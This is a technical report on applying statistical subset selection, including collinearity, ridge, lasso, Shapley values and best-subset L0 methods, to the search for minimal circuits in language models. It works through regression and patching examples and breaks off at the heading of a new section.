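# Subset selection against redundant features as a way to find the minimal components behind a model behaviour

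## Components, circuits and regression: the background

Subset selection is the statistical problem of choosing, from many measured quantities, a small set that is enough to predict an outcome. A similar problem comes up in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Hundreds of thousands of a language model's parts may be active when it gives a particular answer to some kind of prompt, and a researcher wants to find the smallest set that produces the answer. The common approach is to score every part and keep those with the highest scores. This may not find the smallest set, since in statistics the smallest set often differs from the top-ranked variables.

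Small sets of components are useful in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms and predicting how they will act in new situations. A monitor on ten components takes less compute and is easier to check than a monitor on ten thousand, and an edit to ten components leaves more of the model unchanged. Small sets also take less time to inspect by hand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) reports that each mechanism took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret, including one that only picks the right closing quotation mark in Python code, even though the models had been trained with most connections at zero to make the mechanisms small.

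### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing itself. A late layer can therefore use the output of any earlier layer, not only the one just before it.

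Attention heads move information between tokens. At the last word of "The Colosseum is in", a head computes a weight for that word and each word before it, collects information mainly from the words with high weights, and adds the result to the stream at the last position. Feedforward blocks, also called MLPs, sit between the attention layers. They work on each position separately and consist of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean a single value output by the block's nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed vector, and the block's output is the sum of these products. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

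The number of components in a model depends heavily on what counts as one component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in open models of two to four billion parameters, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Neurons are awkward units because many of them respond to several unrelated things, which researchers commonly put down to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first in more convenient units. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

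$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets low values to zero, and the entries of $f(x)$ are the SAE features. An autoencoder for compression has fewer units than inputs. An SAE has many more, but training allows only a few of them to be active at once, by minimising

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

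where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. For one small Qwen3 model, He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active ones per token. To find features connected with refusal, they ran a hacking request and its refusal through the model and looked for the features that were active often and strongly on the words of the refusal. They then used such features to steer the model toward refusing.

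A component is any part of a network that a researcher can keep or remove: a neuron, an attention head, a whole MLP block, an SAE feature, or an edge (the connection that carries one unit's output to another).

### Patching

A component can be active while a model produces an answer, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Patching tests for dependence by replacing the component's activation with a reference value and observing what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher then repeats this for every other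 component of interest.

The second prompt determines which components the test can detect. Both landmark prompts are English statements about a location, so components that deal only with English or with locations will show no effect. With an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the second prompt, the test would instead detect components that track language.

The reference value can also be zero, or the component's mean over a set of prompts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred the mean because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. They studied sentences about two people and took the means over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who and kept the grammar.

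An attribution score measures how much one component contributes to an output. It can be computed directly by patching the component and recording the change in the output, but this requires one run of the model per component and prompt, or 300,000 runs per prompt for 300,000 neurons. Estimating the scores from gradients takes less computation. This method multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two inputs by the sensitivity of the output to that activation, and it scores all the components together. Li and Subramani use a refined version that averages the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs.

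### Behaviours and circuits

A behaviour is a measurable output of the model on a defined set of prompts. One example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the behaviour as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, the difference averaged 3.56.

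A circuit is a set of components proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". No other component matters in this example. Formally, the model is a graph with components as nodes, and a circuit is a subgraph, though many papers list only the nodes and leave the edges implicit.

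Researchers test a proposed circuit with two measurements. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when they patch everything outside the circuit. Necessity is how much of the behaviour is lost when they patch the circuit itself.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) puts both on a common scale and calls necessity "kill". Let $Y$ be the average measure of the behaviour, with a subscript for what the researcher has patched: nothing, all the candidate components, only those outside the circuit, or only the circuit.

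$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y_{outside} - Y_{all}}{Y_{nothing} - Y_{all}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{Y_{nothing} - Y_{circuit}}{Y_{nothing} - Y_{all}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything patched. If it is 3 with only the circuit left unpatched, faithfulness is 0.75. If it is 2.5 with only the circuit patched, necessity is 0.375. Necessity can be lower than faithfulness because backup components elsewhere may take over when the circuit is patched.

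Papers define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues report it as the difference between the circuit's performance and the whole model's, so zero is best. Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and make-up, reasoning that a model loses some ability no matter what is removed.

Neither formula includes the size of the circuit, so the whole network, taken as its own circuit, scores a perfect 1 on both. Finding the smallest set therefore requires a separate criterion, which researchers often don't apply. Heimersheim and Nanda say that much of the literature tests only whether a set of components is sufficient and does not claim that it is the smallest.

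### Linear regression

Statisticians have worked on the same demand in a simpler setting. Suppose an analyst has the sale prices of 500 houses and, for each house, its floor area, number of rooms, age and distance from a station. Linear regression predicts the price as a weighted sum of the other figures:

$$y = X\beta + e$$

The target $y$ is the list of 500 prices. The data matrix $X$ has a row for each house and a column for each predictor, $\beta$ holds one coefficient per predictor, and $e$ is the error. The usual method, least squares, finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Each coefficient is the change in predicted price when its predictor increases by one unit and the other predictors stay the same.

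When there are thousands of predictors, an analyst often assumes that the true model is sparse, meaning that all but a few of its coefficients are zero. The analyst then has to find which coefficients are nonzero.

### Ranking and selection

Ranking scores each item on its own and keeps the top $k$, while selection scores whole sets and keeps the best one. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) explain this difference for statistical prediction in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. Sets produced by ranking are nested, so the top three always contain the top two, but the best set of three predictors does not have to contain the best pair, or even the best single predictor.

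One of Guyon and Elisseeff's constructed examples works like a staircase light with a switch at each end. The position of either switch alone gives no information about whether the light is on, so a ranking of individual predictors would put both at the bottom, even though the two positions together determine the answer. More often, a ranking fails in the opposite way, filling the top of the list with near-copies that score well because they carry the same information. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that taking the most relevant predictors is usually not the best way to predict well, particularly when those predictors are redundant. A good small set may also leave out many relevant predictors, which matters to a researcher who wants to find everything involved in a behaviour and not just enough to reproduce it.

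Ranking is still used because it takes little compute. It needs only one score per item, and under some conditions, such as independent predictors, it can be optimal. Subset selection has to search among $2^p$ subsets of $p$ items. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Practical methods therefore search only part of the space, for instance by adding or removing one item at a time.

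Researchers use both approaches on neural networks. For each prompt, Li and Subramani rank components by attribution score and build a circuit from the top 1 to 30 per cent. Gao and colleagues use selection, training a mask with an on-off switch for each component to keep both the task error and the circuit size low. The method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues combines elements of both. It scores whole sets of components during its search, then produces a ranking whose top entries become the circuit.

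### The correspondence under test

Williams and Hannig (2017), in *Non-penalized Variable Selection in High-dimensional Linear Model Settings via Generalized Fiducial Inference*, argue that standard regression methods select predictors by the size of their coefficients, which is unreliable when some predictors are nearly linear combinations of others. They instead reject any set of predictors whose prediction a smaller set can match to within a tolerance, and call the remaining sets epsilon-admissible. The proposal examined in this report is to apply this criterion to neural networks to look for minimal circuits.

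Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so Ferrando and colleagues can write a token's logit as a sum with one term for each attention head and MLP block, plus a term for the original token vector. This sum looks much like a regression equation. The table shows how the two correspond and where the correspondence could fail.

| In regression | In a network | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
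| Row of $X$: one observation | One prompt | Researchers often write the prompts themselves, from templates |
| Predictor: one column of $X$ | Component, with its activation on each prompt | Components feed into one another |
| Target $y$ | Behaviour, such as a logit difference | The model computes its output exactly, with no error term |
| Coefficient | Weight or attribution score | An attribution score changes with the reference value |
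| Dropping a predictor | Patching a component | The analyst refits the other coefficients; the network's weights stay as they were |
| Sparse true model | Circuit | A small circuit may not exist |

The weights in the fourth row can belong to the network or to a probe, which is a classifier that a researcher fits to the network's activations to predict some property of the input. A linear probe is close to ordinary regression, so the statistical argument should apply to it with little change. The argument is less secure for circuits because patching an early attention head can change the activation of every component after it, whereas dropping floor area from the house data leaves the column for number of rooms unchanged. The correspondence is a hypothesis that may hold for some kinds of component and some behaviours but not others.

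## Why coefficient and attribution magnitudes mislead under correlation

When the predictors in an additive model such as linear regression are uncorrelated, a large coefficient on a standardised predictor means that it helps the prediction a lot. This stops being true under collinearity, where one predictor is nearly a linear combination of others.

Suppose the house-price data contain floor area twice, once from a surveyor and once from the tax register. Both columns equal the true floor area plus a small measurement error, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The analyst rescales each column to a standard deviation of 1. A house one standard deviation larger than average sells for 50,000 pounds more, and other factors add variation in price with a standard deviation of 100,000 pounds. Since the two columns are equally accurate, the best prediction gives each a coefficient of 25,000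 pounds.

### Variance inflation

The variance of a least-squares coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error, $n$ is the number of observations, $s_j^2$ is the variance of predictor $j$, and $R_j^2$ is the share of that variance which the other predictors explain. Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the predictor is unrelated to the others, and it grows without limit as $R_j^2$ approaches 1.

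With two predictors, $R_j^2$ is their squared correlation, here 0.9801. The factor is 1/0.0199, or about 50, so the standard error is about seven times larger than it would be for uncorrelated columns. With 500 houses, the standard error rises from 4.5 to 32, which is larger than the coefficient of 25 that the analyst is trying to measure. Reducing it to 4.5 again would take about 25,000 houses.

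The error is so large because only houses where the surveyor and the register disagree reveal the columns' separate effects, and that disagreement makes up just 2 per cent of each column's variance.

The errors in the two coefficients almost cancel. If the surveyor's coefficient comes out 32 too high, the register's comes out about 32 too low, which gives 57 and -7. In roughly four samples out of ten, one of the two is negative, as if a larger recorded floor area made a house cheaper. Their sum has a standard error of only 4.5, so the errors barely affect the predicted prices, and an analyst who only wants predictions may never notice them.

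Variance inflation is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide what to do about it. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes *Lecture 17* (2015) point out that a large variance inflation factor violates no assumption of the model, and describe the common cutoff of 10 as folklore of unknown origin. The notes also show why checking correlations between pairs of columns can miss redundancy. A column that is the exact average of two independent columns has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, yet it adds no information when both are already included.

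### What other methods report for the two columns

The first three rows of the table give coefficients for a sample in which least squares returns 57 and -7. The last two rows give shares of the price variance that floor area explains, calculated as if the analyst had unlimited data.

| Method | Surveyor's column | Register's column |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 57 | -7 |
| Ridge | 27 | 21 |
| Lasso | 48 | 0 |
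| Leave-one-out | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% |

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error. That sum is 1,250 for coefficients of 25 and 25, and 2,500 for 50 and 0, so the penalty favours an even split. With $\lambda$ at 50, as in the table, ridge shrinks the sum of the two coefficients by 5 per cent and their difference by 91 per cent. It therefore removes most of the instability, but it keeps both columns.

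The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values instead. This sum is 50 whether the coefficients are 25 and 25 or 50 and 0, so the penalty doesn't favour either split. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that for exact copies the lasso has no unique solution, whereas any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge, gives the copies equal coefficients. They note that with near-copies the lasso tends to keep one member of a group, and that which one it keeps is close to arbitrary. In this sample it keeps the surveyor's column because that column happens to correlate slightly better with price, and another sample of 500 houses could reverse the result. The lasso can also keep both columns, if the penalty is mild and least squares gives both clearly positive coefficients.

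Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, because they wanted related predictors to enter or leave the model together. Their motivating case was genetics, where a researcher wants to see every gene in a pathway. For two coefficients of the same sign they prove that

$$\frac{|\hat\beta_i - \hat\beta_j|}{\sum_k |y_k|} \le \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two predictors and $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the ridge part. The gap closes as the correlation approaches 1. This is useful for finding everything related to an outcome, but it works against finding a small set. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, object that the elastic net often keeps several redundant variables from the same group.

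A common remedy for arbitrary selection, repeating it on many random subsamples and keeping the predictors chosen most often, also fails when predictors are near-copies. Zhang and colleagues give an example from breast cancer data with two pairs of genes, correlated at 0.974 and 0.994. The procedure selects one gene of a pair in about half the subsamples and the other gene in the rest, so neither looks stable even though both are strongly associated with the outcome. On synthetic data with a stability cutoff of 0.8, it selected no predictors and had a test error of 17.38. Zhang and colleagues' method compares the spaces that sets of columns span, so it treats two sets as almost the same when the columns of one are near-copies of the columns of the other. It kept 12 predictors and had a test error of 0.32.

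Leave-one-out measures a column's importance by refitting the model without it and recording how much the error increases. For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, write this as the squared coefficient times the part of the column's variance that the other columns can't explain. For each floor-area column that is 25² × 0.0199, or about 12, while the two columns together explain about 2,490. Exact copies would each score zero. Each score is correct, since dropping either column alone barely increases the error, but two scores near zero don't justify dropping both.

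Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A column's value is the average gain from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the columns. Adding the surveyor's column gains 2,475 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, so it gets half of the total. In Verdinelli and Wasserman's example with $d$ exact copies, each copy gets $1/d$ of the credit, so a strong signal present in 100 columns looks like 100 weak ones. A column with a true coefficient of zero can also get a high Shapley value if it is correlated with columns that affect the outcome.

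Dividing the leave-one-out score by the part of the column's variance that the other columns don't explain cancels the effect of correlation and returns the squared coefficient. This gives 625 for each floor-area column. But to estimate this value from 500 houses, the analyst needs the coefficients that least squares estimates so poorly. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases. They settle on a slightly modified leave-one-out measure as the simplest and most reliable option.

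Patching resembles leave-one-out, but nothing in the network is refitted. If a network's output were a sum in which the two columns had weights of 25 and 25, patching one column would remove half of floor area's contribution, a much larger effect than leave-one-out measures. With weights of 57 and -7, patching would give the two columns very different scores although they carry the same information. The score would be smaller in a network where backup components compensate for the patched one, which cannot happen in a purely additive model.

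### Suppressor variables

A column can also have a large coefficient without carrying any of the signal, in which case statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second contains only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract, $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the weights are 1 and -1. A researcher who took the size of each weight as the amount of signal in that channel would conclude that both channels contain it equally.

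The channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two conditions to be told apart differ in the average of the first channel but not the second. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone correlates with the correct label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04, while the weighted combination reaches 0.92.

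To find where a signal is present, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's output. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, made up of 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent noise. The raw classifier weights correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The covariances correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. Even when a penalty makes the weights sparse, the signal may also be in channels with zero weight. The weights can indicate the layout if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings.

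Suppressors also complicate the case for subset selection. The smallest set that recovers the signal exactly includes the heartbeat channel, so a search for that set would keep it. The channel's large weight correctly reflects its usefulness. Similarly, a small set of components that predicts some property well may include components that don't represent that property at all.

### Bad estimates, divided credit and the wrong question

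The claim that magnitudes mislead can mean three things, and they do not apply equally to neural networks.

A coefficient's magnitude can mislead because the estimate is bad, as with the coefficients of 57 and -7. More data solves this problem. With 50,000 houses, the standard error would fall from 32 to about 3, and both coefficients would settle near 25. Williams and Hannig use the same argument to motivate their criterion. A probe's weights are also estimates, since a researcher fits them to a limited sample of activations, whereas a network's own weights are the exact numbers it computes with. Attribution scores vary with the choice of prompts, but averaging a patching effect over prompts involves no regression, so collinearity does not inflate the error.

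A small coefficient can also be an accurate estimate when a feature's effect is split among several copies. Suppose the data include the age of each house, which is uncorrelated with floor area and has a coefficient of -30. Ranking the coefficients by absolute size puts age first, above the two floor-area columns at 25 each. An analyst who used this ranking to choose a single column would keep age, which explains 900 units of price variance, although either floor-area column alone would explain 2,475.

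Finally, a coefficient can mislead by measuring something other than what the analyst wants to know. If the coefficient of age is changed to -20, the top two columns in the ranking are now the two measurements of floor area, which together explain 2,488. One floor-area column and age would explain 2,875. All the coefficients in this example are correct, but none of them shows whether another column could replace the one it belongs to.

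For circuits, then, the argument for searching over sets has to rest mainly on divided credit and on the difference between the two questions. Bad estimates, the problem most familiar from statistics, apply much more directly to probes than to circuits.

### Weight size and importance in trained networks

Two recent studies compared the size of weights with their measured importance in trained networks. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined three image classifiers, the small LeNet-5 and the deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Despite its title, the paper studied individual connection weights. It ranked them by absolute size and by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by slightly more than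 25 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent expected for unrelated rankings.

Large weights did matter as a group. Adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When the researchers removed one tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest, the networks recovered well from every removal except that of the largest weights. In the two ResNets, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other bands of large weights.

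The low overlap is weaker evidence against ranking weights by size than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that removing one weight from a large network changes its accuracy by little more than noise, so the importance ranking, which is based on single removals, is less reliable for the ResNets than for LeNet. Also, if two weights do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, and both will rank as unimportant. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the importance ranking rather than the ranking by size.

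In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues used Shapley values, which avoid this problem because they are calculated by removing many combinations of units. They trained networks with 5 to 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with a lasso-type penalty on the weights, a ridge-type penalty or no penalty, and repeated each setup ten times. For each neuron, they compared the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights with its Shapley contribution to accuracy.

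Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons and rose in larger ones. With the lasso-type penalty, it was high at every size. Dixit and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that every neuron in a small network contributes, so differences in weight mean little, while in a larger network a few neurons dominate and accumulate large weights.

The penalties also reduced the number of neurons the networks relied on. In penalised networks of 200 neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Unpenalised networks still reached 50 per cent accuracy without their top 40. So weight size was most informative in networks that had already learned to rely on a few neurons.

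Both studies show that weight size can be a poor guide to importance, but neither measured how correlated the units were, so they don't establish that collinearity was the cause. They also didn't test whether a search over sets would have found a smaller sufficient group.

### Where ranking by magnitude works

If the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the $k$ columns whose coefficients are largest in absolute value are the best set of $k$, because each column reduces the squared error by an amount proportional to its squared coefficient, whatever else is in the model. The choice of penalty hardly matters in this case, since ridge and the lasso both preserve the order of the coefficients they leave nonzero. In Zou and Hastie's formulas, ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by the same number, and the lasso reduces each one's absolute value by the same amount, stopping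 at zero.

Ranking can save enough computation to justify some loss of accuracy, even when predictors are correlated. Zou and Hastie point out that several methods for analysing gene activity have performed well in practice even though they score each gene separately, as if the genes were independent. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that a predictor's coefficient in a linear model is an unambiguous measure of its importance, though they accept that this is debatable.

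Moderate correlation makes coefficients much less unstable than a correlation of 0.99 does. In a two-predictor model, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of a coefficient by a third and its standard error by about 15 per cent, compared with uncorrelated predictors. This would rarely change the ranking of clearly different coefficients. A researcher can measure the problem by regressing each component's activation on the others and calculating $R_j^2$, but this requires more prompts than components. With 300,000 neurons and 1,000 prompts, a regression can usually reproduce any neuron's activations exactly from the rest, even if the neurons are not redundant. The check therefore only works on smaller groups, such as the attention heads of a single layer.

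## Best-subset selection with an L0 criterion

Best-subset selection scores whole sets of predictors, so near-copies cannot take credit from each other as they do in a ranking. For a chosen size $k$, it solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\beta\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|\beta\|_0$, the L0 norm, is the number of nonzero coefficients. A coefficient of 0.1 uses up one of the $k$ places just as a coefficient of 100 does. In principle, the analyst fits least squares to every set of $k$ columns and keeps the set with the smallest squared error. The coefficients are the ordinary least-squares estimates for that set, without the shrinkage that the lasso applies.

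The penalised form replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ for each predictor:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_0$$

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, point out that the two forms are not equivalent. Every value of $\lambda$ gives the best subset of some size, but varying $\lambda$ may not produce the best subset of every size, as Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff note in *On the Use of Information Criteria for Subset Selection in Least Squares* (2019). Suppose that in the brain recording from the previous section the heartbeat has nine times the variance of the signal. The first channel, which mixes the two, explains only 10 per cent of the signal's variance, and adding the second, which contains only the heartbeat, explains the rest. Any $\lambda$ small enough to justify including the first channel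 for its 10 per cent also justifies adding the second for the other 90. As $\lambda$ falls, the penalised solution therefore jumps from no predictors to two without ever selecting the best single predictor.

### Best subsets need not be nested

When the predictors are uncorrelated, best-subset selection gives the same answer as ranking by coefficient size. Correlation can make it impossible for any ranking to give the right answer at every size. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with variance 1, and let

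$$y = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_3 = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + e}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The third predictor is a noisy measurement of the target, rescaled to variance 1. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that each set explains.

| Set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0.67 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0.50 |
| $x_3$ with $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.00 |

Once $x_1$ is in the model, the unexplained part of $y$ is $x_2$, with variance 1. The part of $x_3$ that $x_1$ does not explain is $(x_2 + e)/\sqrt{3}$, and half of its variance comes from $x_2$. Adding $x_3$ therefore removes half of the remaining variance in $y$, leaving 0.5 of the original 2, so the explained fraction is 0.75.

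The best single predictor is $x_3$, but the best pair leaves it out, so no single ranking of the predictors gives the best subset at both sizes. Forward stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful predictor at each step, starts with $x_3$ and reaches only 0.75 at size two. Backward elimination starts with all three predictors and correctly drops $x_3$, whose coefficient is zero, but must then keep either $x_1$ or $x_2$ as its single predictor, which gives 0.50.

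### Why the problem is hard

Best-subset selection is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. One of those problems translates directly into regression. Suppose an organisation has 300 members and a long list of three-member committees, and we want to know whether some 100 of the committees include every member exactly once. The data matrix has a row for each member and a column for each committee, with a 1 where the member belongs to the committee and a 0 elsewhere. The target is 1 in every row. A fit with zero error and at most 100 columns has to cover all 300 rows with columns that have three nonzero entries each, so the columns cannot overlap, and the fit exists only if there are 100 committees that include every member exactly once.

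Best-subset selection remains hard even if the solution may use many more than $k$ predictors and leave some error. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) prove in *Variable Selection is Hard* that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a solution, even when some set of $k$ predictors is guaranteed to fit the target perfectly. The number of extra predictors their theorem allows grows faster than any power of $\log p$, where $p$ is the total number of predictors.

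These results concern the hardest possible data, and many practical problems are much easier.

### Exact solvers

In 2015 the standard software for exact solutions still stopped at about 30 predictors. Bertsimas and colleagues went further by rewriting the task as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which combines continuous variables with on-off ones. Each predictor gets a switch $z_i$ that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

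$$-M z_i \le \beta_i \le M z_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

A switch at 0 forces the coefficient to zero, and a switch at 1 lets it take any value between $-M$ and $M$. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the largest coefficient in the solution, but an unnecessarily large value slows the solver.

Solvers search the settings of the switches by branch and bound, which Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026) describe in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*. The solver splits the problem into two branches, one with a chosen predictor and one without it. In each branch, it lets the undecided switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the branch's objective. It also looks for good complete solutions. If the best solution so far has an objective of 100 and a branch has a lower bound of 120, the solver can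 discard that branch without examining its sets. The solver also keeps a lower bound for the whole problem, so an analyst who stops early still learns how far the best solution can be from the optimum.

With this approach, Bertsimas and colleagues found provably optimal subsets among hundreds of predictors in minutes. With one or two thousand predictors and at most 100 observations, they found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality. More recent solvers handle larger problems. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports finding a certified optimal subset of 10 predictors from 16,000 in 151 seconds. The data were synthetic, with a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the objective included a ridge term. On the same problem, the commercial solver Gurobi still had an optimality gap of 100 per cent after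 two hours, and another solver, Mosek, ran out of memory.

That is more than the number of attention heads and MLP blocks in the language models from the first section, but far less than the number of neurons. Near-identical columns are another obstacle, because the branches that contain one or the other have almost equal bounds, so the solver can rarely discard either branch early.

### Coordinate descent and swaps

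Hazimeh and Mazumder (2020), in *Fast Best Subset Selection*, give up the proof of optimality for speed. Their method works on the penalised form and updates one coefficient at a time. With columns rescaled to length 1, it computes the value $\tilde\beta_i$ that fits best with the other coefficients held fixed. It keeps this value if $|\tilde\beta_i| \ge \sqrt{2\lambda}$ and otherwise sets the coefficient to zero. Including the predictor lowers half the squared error by $\tilde\beta_i^2/2$ but adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the method keeps it only if $\tilde\beta_i^2/2 \ge \lambda$.

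Such a search can get stuck. In the three-predictor example, let the objective be half the mean squared error plus 0.1 per predictor. Using $x_3$ alone gives an objective of 0.43. Adding $x_1$ raises it to 0.45, replacing $x_3$ with $x_1$ raises it to 0.60, and removing $x_3$ raises it to 1. No single change lowers the objective, but the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 0.20. To reach that pair, the search has to remove $x_3$ and add both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same move.

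Hazimeh and Mazumder therefore alternate the one-at-a-time updates with a search for exchanges that remove up to $m$ predictors from the set and add up to $m$ others. A larger $m$ rules out more poor stopping points, and a large enough $m$ leaves only the true optimum. Single swaps are practical for up to a million predictors. Larger exchanges need a mixed-integer solver, which can handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 predictors.

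Swaps help more when predictors are highly correlated. Hazimeh and Mazumder simulated 1,000 predictors, of which 20 had an effect. The correlation between neighbouring predictors was either 0.9 or 0.5, and it faded with distance. At 0.9, the version with swaps always recovered exactly the right 20 predictors when it had about 900 observations or more. Forward stepwise selection did so about 30 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations, and the lasso never did. At 0.5, the method needed only about 300 observations, and swaps made little difference.

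### What happens to near-duplicates

In the house-price data, ranking by coefficient size put age first. Best-subset selection instead chooses a floor-area column at size one, and a floor-area column and age at size two. It leaves out the duplicate floor-area column, which would take up a place in the subset and explain only about 12 more units of price variance.

The choice between the two copies depends on noise, as it does with the lasso. In the sample where least squares gave coefficients of 57 and -7, the surveyor's column alone explains about 2,507 units and the register's about 2,443, and another sample could easily reverse that order. Unlike the lasso, best-subset selection gives the chosen column its full coefficient of 50. Bertsimas and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a column that enters without shrinkage leaves little for its correlated substitutes to explain.

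An analyst can deal with the arbitrary choice by finding all the good sets. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) modify branch and bound to collect every set of at most $k$ predictors whose objective is close to the best. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. For the house prices, it would include one set with age and the surveyor's floor-area column, and another with age and the register's column. The analyst could then see that age is needed and that the two floor-area columns are interchangeable.

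The L0 criterion counts predictors and has no term for correlation, so it removes duplicates only when the limit or penalty on the number of predictors is strict enough. If the analyst sets $k$ at 3 and no other column adds more than 12 units, the second floor-area column is selected again. The same happens under the penalised form when the penalty per predictor is low enough. Williams and Hannig's criterion instead explicitly tests whether a smaller set could give the same prediction.

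### Removing predictors without refitting

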